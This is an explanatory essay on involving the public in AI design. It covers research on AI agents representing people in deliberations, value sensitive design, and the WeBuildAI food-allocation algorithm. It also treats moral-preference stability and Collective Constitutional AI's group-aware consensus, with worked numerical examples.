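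The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 746 Americans from an online research platform. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three different ways, each time on a randomly chosen topic:

| Process | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent to the discussion | 6.9 |
| Giving views to a single AI system, which wrote the policy | 6.1 |

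On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, joining in person scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single system and sending an agent scored 0.26 above it. Sending an agent therefore achieved 68% of the gain from joining in person. It achieved 82% of the gain in perceived fairness, but only a little over half of the gain on the direct comparison in the table.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because nobody compared what the agents wrote with what the same people would have argued face to face with other people. Some participants were unhappy, including one whose agent was "steamrolled".

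Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, to see what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each invented person wanted. For example, if someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40, and the match is 100 minus half of that, or 80. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write at length or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying language model. Two people with the same views could therefore have unequal influence because one had a better model or knew how to instruct it.

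Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, studied agents on a public website. Each agent interviews its user, stores notes about them, and can then join discussions without asking. Within each discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

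The agents may have been expressing the language model's usual view of a topic instead of their users' views. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who gave those interviews may have differed from other users. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have looked at them.

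These agents at least represented real people who had agreed to use them. An absent group has given no interviews, so a team would have to simulate its members from statistics or other people's accounts. Low and colleagues object that people simulated this way "have no way to see, sanction, or correct" a system that may affect their lives. Ajmani and colleagues argue that participation is meaningful only if people are informed, then consent, and then can shape the outcome. A simulation of claimants meets none of these conditions, since the real claimants may not know it exists, and an objection it generates is not a refusal by any of them.

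Simulated people may also object too rarely. When Anthis and colleagues asked agents to write policies in open-ended discussions, the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers had the agents divide a budget instead, partly because that task forced a conflict.

Even a small, biased sample of real people has an advantage over a simulation, because those people can tell a team things that no model has learned. The case for simulation is stronger when agents represent real people, because they could let a night-shift worker contribute to a dozen discussions after one interview. They would do less for someone who distrusts the organisation too much to give the interview. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. A benefits office could reasonably use simulated claimants to find confusing questions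 in a draft survey, provided it then gave the survey to real claimants.

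## Turning what communities value into design requirements

People at a workshop seldom speak in terms that an engineer can test. Someone asked about an AI tool for a rural clinic might say, "It must work for us." The team has to turn that remark into design requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must or must not do. Each step involves a choice, and the person who made the remark may not recognise the result.

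Some projects identify what communities value but don't turn it into design requirements. *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health*, by Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, describes a 2024 workshop in Ontario about two models that predict diabetes and its complications. The 30 participants included six patients and caregivers and 12 members of the project team. They ranked trust, equity, accountability, transparency, co-design and value alignment highest among ten principles for involving communities, and suggested ways to put each into practice. The ranking may help the project treat the community well, but an engineer could not use it to test either model.

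### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method for accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, divide the work into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the team identifies the people a system affects and defines the values at stake. In an empirical one, it uses interviews, surveys, experiments or observation to learn how those people understand the values and what they do in practice. In a technical one, it examines which features of a technology help or hinder those values, and designs features that support them. The team moves back and forth between the three because a finding in one can change the others.

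In an early example, Friedman and other researchers wanted web browser users to give informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. They began with a definition from research ethics, which required that users receive accurate information, understand it, be competent to decide, act without coercion and have a clear chance to refuse. They then checked how the two leading browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999, and found that both still accepted every cookie by default. They redesigned another browser, Mozilla, so that a sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived and let the user manage it.

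Trials of the new design led the researchers to add a criterion that ethical analysis had not supplied. They included "minimal distraction" in their definition because people who face constant requests for consent may start to accept or refuse without thinking.

Values can also affect fundamental technical choices. UrbanSim, another project that Friedman and colleagues describe, simulates how a city would grow under different policies. Some residents care about how walkable their neighbourhood is. To model walkability, the developers had to divide the city into smaller areas than a model of car traffic needs. If they had learned of this concern only after building a coarser model, they might have had to rebuild much of it.

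Under this method, designers consider both users and "indirect stakeholders", people who are affected by the system but do not use it. Designers of medical records systems, for example, have often considered doctors, hospitals and insurers but given too little attention to patients' privacy.

### From a value to a test

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, translates values into design requirements in two steps. A value, such as animal welfare, is too general to guide a design. A norm defines what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and a design requirement makes the norm specific. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes an example from a lecture by Van de Poel on housing for hens. Animal welfare leads to the norm that a hen should have enough living space, which in turn leads to requirements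 of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. An inspector can check those figures with a tape measure, but the measurement does not show whether 450 square centimetres, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, is enough space for a hen.

Before turning a value into design requirements, the team has to decide what the value means, because the same app could satisfy one meaning and violate another. Van de Poel compares three ideas of privacy for a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a way to choose who sees their data and to change that choice later. If it means that information should flow only where people would find it appropriate, the app might share a diagnosis with a doctor but never with an employer.

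Suppose a team is designing a tool that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. A nurse at a rural clinic takes the photographs, and the tool recommends whether to refer the patient to a hospital. Three people at a workshop agree that "it must work for us", but each gives a different answer when the team asks what could go wrong.

| Concern | Value | Norm | Design requirement |
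|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse says the clinic can lose its internet connection for days | Access to care | The clinic can screen patients without a connection | After seven days offline, the tool still gives a result within two minutes |
| An older patient doubts that the developers tested the tool on people her age | Fairness | The tool is safe for every group of patients, not just on average | In each patient group, the tool misses at most 10% of the people who need a referral |
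| A patient remembers going to hospital without knowing why | Respect | Patients understand their result and what to do next | After hearing the explanation in their own language, at least nine in ten patients can repeat both points in their own words |

The team can test the first requirement by disconnecting the tool for a week, and the third by asking patients to explain their results. Testing the second takes more data than the team might expect. If the tool's true miss rate in a group were exactly 10%, the chance that it would catch all of *n* cases would be 0.9 to the power *n*. With six cases, that chance is 53%, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence that the miss rate is below 10%. The chance first falls below 5% at 29 cases, so even if the tool misses none, the team needs 29 confirmed cases from each group to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below the limit. If the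 tool misses one, the team needs 46. Where one person in ten needs a referral, finding 29 cases means examining about 290 people from that group.

A team can also take its norms from published principles. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* does this for the value of avoiding harm, using principles for socially beneficial AI to connect that value to technical requirements. This saves time, but the norms then come from the people who wrote the principles rather than from the clinic's patients.

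### When requirements conflict

A tool that referred everybody would never miss a case, so it would meet the second requirement, but it would be useless and would send healthy people on long journeys to hospital. The limit on missed cases therefore needs to be paired with a limit on unnecessary referrals, though tightening one usually makes the other harder to meet.

Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such conflicts. The team could put both harms on a common scale and look for the best balance, or set a minimum standard for each and accept any design that meets both. It could also specify one of the values differently, for instance by limiting patients' travel time instead of the number of referrals. Or it could look for a new design that avoids the conflict, such as having a specialist review doubtful photographs when the connection returns.

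When the conflict is between people, Van de Poel suggested using the chain to find the level at which they disagree, the Delft Design for Values Institute reports. A health official and a patient might both support fairness, but the official means that every clinic should have the tool, while the patient means that it should work equally well for everyone. They could argue about the 10% limit without discovering that they mean different things by fairness.

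### Where meaning gets lost

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participatory machine-learning projects and turn participants' contributions into something developers can use. They found a tension between the messy information that people provide and the rigid formats that machine learning needs. Interviewees also often found it harder to involve people affected by a system than to involve its users. At the clinic, for example, the team could easily ask the nurse a follow-up question but might never speak to the older patient again. Cooper and Zafiroglu did not interview participants, who might have noticed other losses.

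In the eye-screening example, the definition of a missed case could leave out part of the original concern. Cataracts, which are common among older people, can make a photograph of the retina unreadable. Suppose 100 older patients need a referral. The tool cannot read 20 of their photographs, and it misses the disease in four of the other 80. An engineer who counts only readable photographs reports a miss rate of 4 out of 80, or 5%, and the tool passes. But if the clinic also sends home the 20 patients whose photographs were unreadable, 24 of the 100 leave without the referral they need, and the woman who raised the concern would probably count all of them as missed.

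She is unlikely to spot the problem in a sentence about miss rates, so the team should keep her original words beside the requirement and show her some cases that the requirement would allow. For example, the clinic might send home a patient with cataracts because the tool could not read the photograph. If she says that the tool has failed this patient, the team can count unreadable photographs as misses unless the clinic refers the patient anyway. The team should also tell her that, with this change, some people with healthy retinas would have to travel to hospital too.

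The team can also work backwards by asking what each requirement is for. This would have helped with a request from the child-welfare workshops described below. Participants wanted prediction models to exclude demographic data and postcodes because they thought using this data would justify discrimination against poor and Black families. Some researchers argue, however, that demographic data can help reduce disparities in a model's results. If a team just deleted the data, it could satisfy the request while worsening the discrimination that participants were worried about. The team would need to show participants the results with and without the data before settling the requirement.

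### Rules for chatbots from four communities

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt by Google DeepMind to derive rules for language models from community discussions. The researchers held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, with two 90-minute sessions for each of four communities in the United States: women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. In total, 44 people took part.

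The researchers asked experts to list common forms of hateful or harmful speech about each community. They then used a language model to generate conversations on those themes and selected ambiguous ones. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot said the user would probably qualify, but changed its answer after learning that the user had worked as a software engineer for five years. One participant worried that such a reply could discourage someone from pursuing higher education. Participants rated each conversation individually, discussed it, and rated it again.

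Two of the researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They also merged similar rules. For example, three groups had produced rules against making assumptions about users, and the combined version added an exception for anything the user had stated explicitly. An expert on each community compared the rules with participants' remarks, which can catch a misleading paraphrase. The participants did not check the rules themselves, and only they could say whether they would accept that exception.

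The researchers compared the resulting 38 rules with developers' rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules by theme, counting some under more than one. The table shows each theme's share of the total.

| Theme | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Honesty about itself | 16% | 21% | 0% | 11% |
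| Human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Humility | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Factual accuracy | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |

Participants wanted chatbots to cite sources, admit uncertainty and explain the context of social issues. Some rules were specific to one community. Latino participants, for instance, did not want chatbots to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

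The choice of conversations probably explains part of the difference from the developers' rules. The researchers left out highly toxic examples to protect participants, who therefore had less reason to propose rules against extreme harm. The comparison uses developers' rules from 2022 and 2023, not those of current models. The researchers also did not train a model on the 38 rules, so the study does not show whether those rules would make a chatbot better.

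In Van de Poel's terms, many of the rules are still norms. One is that a chatbot should give several perspectives on political issues but make clear when the facts strongly favour one side. Bergman and colleagues think people judging a chatbot's answers could find such rules hard to apply. A developer would still have to decide which issues count as political and how strong the evidence must be.

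### From community input to working software

In *REConnect*, Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) looked back at 26 projects in which student teams from the University of Victoria, in Canada, worked with communities between 2022 and 2025 with the aim of putting software into use. They analysed three in depth: BloodSync, a platform for coordinating blood supplies in rural Nepal; Herluma, which helps women facing homelessness in Canada find shelter; and BridgingRoots, a tool for reviving an Indigenous language. The study covers software in general, not AI in particular, but AI developers also have to turn what communities value into design requirements.

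Damian and colleagues concluded that the work depended on building trusting relationships, designing the software with the people who would use it, and helping them bring about change themselves. The teams stayed in contact with communities for between four months and about three years, which gave people far more time to correct a misunderstanding than a 90-minute focus group does.

The study also warns against leaving this work to AI. Language models can sort thousands of app reviews into themes, but they do not reveal the informal leaders or historical mistrust that may determine whether a community adopts a system. Mistakes in requirements also have more direct effects when developers use the requirements to prompt code-writing AI. If the eye-screening team prompted the AI with its flawed definition of a missed case, the error could go straight into the software.

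Four representatives of community partners reviewed the conclusions and said they matched their experience of what made the projects succeed. This check is useful but weak for 26 projects, and partners from failed projects might have given a different account. Damian and colleagues were also mostly based at the university that ran the programme.

### Whether to build the system at all

After the lecture in which Van de Poel used the hen-housing example, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel agreed that the question was morally important but said that the method did not cover it. The method derives requirements from values only after someone has decided what to design, so a team can follow it correctly and still improve a product that should not exist.

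Child welfare agencies in several US states use predictive risk models, which draw on government records to help staff decide which families to investigate. An earlier study, conducted with an agency, asked affected people about particular design choices. It found that they distrusted the system and recommended greater transparency and better communication. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently of any agency and asked whether the models should be used at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the child welfare system and people who worked in it.

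The developers wanted the models to predict which children were at risk. Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many participants thought the real problem was that agencies punished poor families instead of helping them. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and took her child. A more accurate model might not have changed how the agency responded.

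Participants proposed other uses for the data. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had grown up in foster care, said six past cases showed that the system had failed a family six times: "It's measuring the system." On this view, agencies should use the records to evaluate themselves. Others proposed a tool to advise teachers and other mandated reporters when not to report suspected abuse. Many proposals, such as smaller caseloads, better training and giving money directly to families, needed no new technology. For comparison, the developers of one county's model had received more than $1 million.

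The survey does not show what affected families in general think. Stapleton and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and an organisation for affected parents, which may have attracted critics of the system. A few participants thought models could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. The study also excluded anyone under 18 and included few people who had been in foster care. Children at risk of abuse could lose the most if an agency abandoned a model that worked, so their interests need to count even when the adults in a workshop reject it.

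Later research suggests that teams still seldom ask the question. In *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity*, Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2025) searched a large library of computing research for work on health AI. They found few papers in which racially marginalised groups helped decide what a tool should do or whether it should exist, though medical journals may contain others.

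Communities need to be asked whether a system is needed before they are asked how to improve it. Otherwise, a parent might suggest removing postcodes from a model, and the agency could present that suggestion as support for the model. Asking early also lets people compare the system with other uses of the money before a contract commits it. Friedman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that technologists ask how to make things safe when an ordinary person might ask, "Do we need these things?" But a refusal has no effect unless someone has the power to stop the project. Because Stapleton and colleagues were independent of the agencies, they were free to ask whether the system was needed, but no agency had to act on the answers.

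The eye-screening team should therefore begin by asking why people in the area lose their sight. If patients already wait 18 months for treatment after a diagnosis, a screening tool would mainly lengthen the queue, and spending the money on another eye surgeon might save more people's sight. If treatment is available but nobody checks patients' eyes in time, the tool could help, and it would then make sense to ask what "it must work for us" means.

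## Letting stakeholders weigh efficiency against equity

Few people could say how many extra miles of driving, or how many needless hospital trips, they would accept for a fairer service. Researchers can instead infer people's priorities from their choices between concrete options, as in a discrete choice experiment. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *WeBuildAI* to design an algorithm with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh.

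Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food that is about to expire. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

The charity wanted an algorithm that would recommend recipients and spread donations more fairly. Equity meant giving food to recipients with greater need, and efficiency meant keeping the distance between donor and recipient short. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time but could leave poorer neighbourhoods with less food.

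Over a year, 23 participants worked on the design: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed every individual session. The researchers recruited everyone except the charity's staff through its contact list, and all but one participant were white. Nobody who ate the food took part. The charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested that they knew little about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them.

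### Agreeing on the factors

The researchers began with what stakeholders had said about fair allocation in an earlier study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017). They kept eight factors that people had mentioned often and that had reliable data.

| Concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Travel time from the donor |
| Need | Number of clients, local poverty rate, local income, local access to fresh food |
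| Past deliveries | Weeks since the last donation, donations in the past three months |
| Type of food | Common (such as bread) or uncommon (such as meat) |

### Learning each person's priorities

Each participant then saw 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of recipients and chose which one should get a donation. The researchers fitted a random-utility model to each person's choices. The model assumes that a person gives every recipient a score for how much good the donation would do there, and that the score varies a little each time:

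uᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x + ε

Here x is the list of facts about a recipient, and βᵢ is the list of weights that person i puts on them. The dot means multiplying each fact by its weight and adding up the results. The last term, ε, is random variation that follows a bell curve. The person picks whichever recipient has the higher score at that moment, so the probability of choosing recipient x over recipient y is

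P(x over y) = Φ((βᵢ · x − βᵢ · y) ÷ s)

where s is the typical size of the random variation in the difference between the two scores. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts that difference into a probability. If the scores are equal the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as x moves further ahead. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that best account for the person's actual choices.

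In this invented example, s is 1 and each fact is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Weight | Pantry | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Poverty rate | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Time since last donation | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Score** | | **0.05** | **0.30** |

The shelter leads by 0.25, so this person would choose it about 60% of the time. If the weight on travel time were −3, the pantry would lead by 0.25 and the person would choose the shelter 40% of the time. The weights therefore show how the person trades efficiency against equity, even though nobody asked the person to state them as numbers.

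Lee and colleagues also tried more complicated models, including neural networks and decision trees. The simple weighted sum was easier to explain, and it predicted people's choices better, probably because there were few answers to learn from.

### Letting people check the model

Participants could also write their own scoring rules, deciding how many points each factor should earn. Writing the rules made some of them notice inconsistencies in their choices. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then compared another 50 to 100 pairs to update their learned models.

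Fifteen participants compared their two models without knowing which was which. Each participant saw graphs of the weights and the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the new answers, and the written rules predicted 78%. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56%, which is close to chance, to 94%.

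Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. One man kept his rules even though they predicted only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions. A member of the charity's staff had written rules that favoured poorer areas, but when she compared pairs she focused on practical matters such as travel time. She chose the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in daily work.

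Her case supports Baum's point that different methods can get different answers from the same person. Because the project used two methods, she could choose between the results.

### Combining the rankings

For each donation, the software uses each participant's model to rank the available organisations. It then combines the rankings by Borda count, a voting rule that gives points by position. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none.

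All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. They reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, while donors were no longer involved after handing over the food.

The next example uses those weights with invented rankings, and treats each group as if its members all agreed.

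| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | After-school club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | After-school club | Pantry |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | After-school club |

- **After-school club:** (46 × 2) + (19 × 1) = 111
- **Shelter:** (24 × 2) + (19 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 97
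- **Pantry:** (46 × 1) + (24 × 1) + (11 × 2) = 92

The club wins, but it would come last if each group had one vote, with three points to the pantry's four and the shelter's five. The choice of group weights can therefore matter as much as anyone's view of the recipients.

In the real system, the members of each group shared its votes equally, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes and each of the eight people from recipient organisations had three. The participants had chosen this arrangement, which makes it easier to defend, but the people who depended on the food had no say in it.

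The software shows a dispatcher the 12 highest-ranked organisations, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all participants welcomed this, partly because a dispatcher might have information that the algorithm lacked, such as which organisation bakes peach pies.

### Effects on equity and distance

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

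| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm improved equity and shortened delivery distances, so the charity would not have had to choose between them. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent deliveries, and had presumably overlooked others that were closer and in greater need. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index of 32, but it did not favour poorer areas as the algorithm did.

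These results do not show that participation caused the improvement, because the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one whose weights they had chosen themselves. The results are also simulated. Volunteers might have declined some of the trips, and the researchers had not yet tried the system in the field.

### How participants saw the charity

All the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm, and made both seem fairer. Eight came to see the charity more favourably or with more sympathy, some because they had found the decisions difficult themselves. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but the volunteers' models gave it less weight than she expected.

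One volunteer trusted the charity less after she discovered that its staff put little weight on the factors she cared about most, including poverty and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it. Her loss of trust was arguably a success, since she now understood the charity's priorities more accurately.

The evidence for these changes is limited because it comes from interviews that the system's designers conducted with volunteers who had stayed for months. One donor considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that would not apply to people who had never met them.

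### Answers that change from day to day

A model of someone's choices is less useful if those choices change from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, which analysed data from 52 people, participants almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. On the hard pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time, and only five people were consistent on every repeated pair.

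Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only about six percentage points more than models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers simulated a person who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models still agreed on only 89% of pairs. The food project had the same problem because it began with 40 to 50 answers from each participant.

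Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a random-utility model predicts. Someone with a 60% chance of choosing the shelter, as in the earlier example, would give different answers on two days 48% of the time.

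People with steady priorities can therefore still give inconsistent answers on close calls, but the inconsistency causes trouble. Close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs competing priorities, and the result matters to the people waiting for a kidney or a food delivery. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same questions on different days when the stakes are high.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. One type of AI model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both respects. A team should follow a real change of mind and ignore an answer that someone gave because they were tired. Keswani and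 colleagues concluded that researchers cannot reliably distinguish the two by looking at choices alone, so they also need to ask for reasons. Writing explicit rules gave the food project's participants a chance to give reasons, as when the volunteer decided that an organisation's size should not matter.

Another remedy is to let people say they cannot decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, examined 20 interviews about kidney allocation and found signs of indecision in 18. They then simulated people with known weights. In one setting, after 100 questions, the total error in the estimated weights was 0.16 when the simulated people had to choose and 0.014 when they could report indecision. The worst possible error is 2. The simulated people reported indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, but real people might also use the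 option to avoid thinking about a hard question.

### What the pairs leave out

People can only weigh the factors that appear in the questions, so the choice of factors shapes the result. Stakeholders in the food project had said that an organisation's speed in distributing food mattered, but the eight factors did not include it. The researchers also left out the type of organisation because they feared it would prompt biased assumptions about the clients. They planned to let participants comment on the choice of factors online, and the dispatcher could consider anything still missing.

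Some priorities will not show up in choices between individual recipients, however good the list of factors is. Suppose two pantries need food and two donations arrive. A participant wants each pantry to get one, but slightly prefers the pantry her sister runs. If asked about each donation separately, her wish for equality doesn't favour either pantry, because the right answer depends on where the other donation goes. Only her slight preference affects her answers, so a model fitted to them would send both donations to her sister's pantry, which is close to the worst result by her own standards.

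Flanigan and Si proved that in cases like this, adding more pairs would never reveal how much the person cares about equality. The food project partly avoided the problem because its pairs included past deliveries, so participants could favour whoever had gone without. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first and then using those statements to interpret their choices.

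Another approach is to ask stakeholders about the results of the whole system. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking which patient should get an organ confuses means with ends. Participants instead compared outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after a transplant and equity, answering about 40 questions each. A computer then searched for the allocation policy that best served their combined priorities. Measured against those priorities, the new policy achieved 95% of the best result possible with hindsight, while current US policy achieved 66%.

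The food charity could similarly ask its stakeholders whether they would prefer an average trip of five miles with a Gini index of 60 or seven miles with an index of 40. This would capture long-run equality directly. But a volunteer may find it easier to picture a particular shelter than a Gini index, and someone still has to choose which outcomes to include.

### Objections that a total can hide

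In the Borda example, the after-school club won even though recipient organisations and donors both put it last. The total of 111 points doesn't show that, or how strongly they objected. A last place earns no points whether the voter thinks the option is slightly worse than the others or completely unacceptable.

The charity's software reduces this problem by showing dispatchers how each group ranked an organisation on average, and how the organisation's score compares with the highest possible. Seven participants wanted it to show each group's first choice as well. However, a staff member said she might use the group rankings only to decide between similar organisations, which would give an objecting group little power.

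A small group could also lose on one donation after another. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a different way of combining views, used by a committee to divide a budget among 30 proposed projects. At a workshop in March 2025, 36 people met in small groups, each of which considered one kind of impact and gave points to the projects that would serve it best. They then voted individually, and the algorithm used both the points and the votes. The method of equal shares, from which the algorithm takes its name, gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, so a minority that agrees on a project can pay for it from its own share. The food charity could try something similar by letting each group direct a portion of the month's donations. Group-aware consensus, which developers have used to write rules for language models, instead looks for options that every group supports.

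Fixed rules, rather than a vote, should settle some objections. In the simulation, Lee and colleagues excluded any organisation that could not handle the type of food or would not be open long enough to receive it. Stakeholders could ask for other rules, such as a limit on how many weeks an eligible organisation can go without a donation, and the Borda count would rank only the choices that met them.

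## Writing public judgments into a language model's rules

Eight factors were enough for the food charity because its algorithm made only one kind of decision. People ask a language model about everything from tax returns to bereavement, which no list of factors could cover. Developers instead write rules in ordinary sentences and train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

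Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to draw rules for a language model from about a thousand members of the public. Anthropic asked people to propose rules and vote on them. OpenAI asked people to rank a chatbot's answers, then tried to work out which rules would produce the answers people preferred.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the participants' votes into a constitution and trained a model on it.

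The researchers used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Participants could add their own statements only after casting 30 votes, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 "seed statements" because people in pilot studies who saw no examples were often confused about what to write.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too garbled to understand, which left 275. They counted a request as irrelevant if a constitution could not make it happen, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". A team repeating the exercise now would have to put that statement to a vote, because an AI agent with an email account can report people, which a chatbot in 2023 could not do.

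The researchers ranked the 275 statements by a measure of agreement called group-aware consensus. Starting from the top, they kept statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged statements that made the same point. For instance, they combined three statements about accessibility into one about understanding and adapting to people with disabilities. Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", the form their training method required.

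The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the one written by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* puts the overlap between the two at roughly 50%. The public constitution focuses more on impartiality and accessibility, and it more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's staff had borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while participants mostly used their own words.

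### How group-aware consensus works

If the researchers had simply counted votes, a large group of like-minded people could have outvoted a smaller one every time. Polis therefore looks for the groups first. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. In this experiment it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement *s* then receives a score:

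GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group g agrees with statement s, and ∏ means multiplying the probabilities for all the groups. The score is 0 if there is any group in which nobody agrees, and 1 if everybody in every group agrees. The invented figures below assume two groups of equal size.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Score |
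|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Statements 1 and 2 have the same average support, but statement 2 scores higher because its support is spread evenly between the groups. Collecting 95 ideas for the public constitution produced a cut-off score of 0.723, so statements 1 and 2 would have failed, statement 3 would have narrowly failed, and statement 4 would have passed. With two groups, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it.

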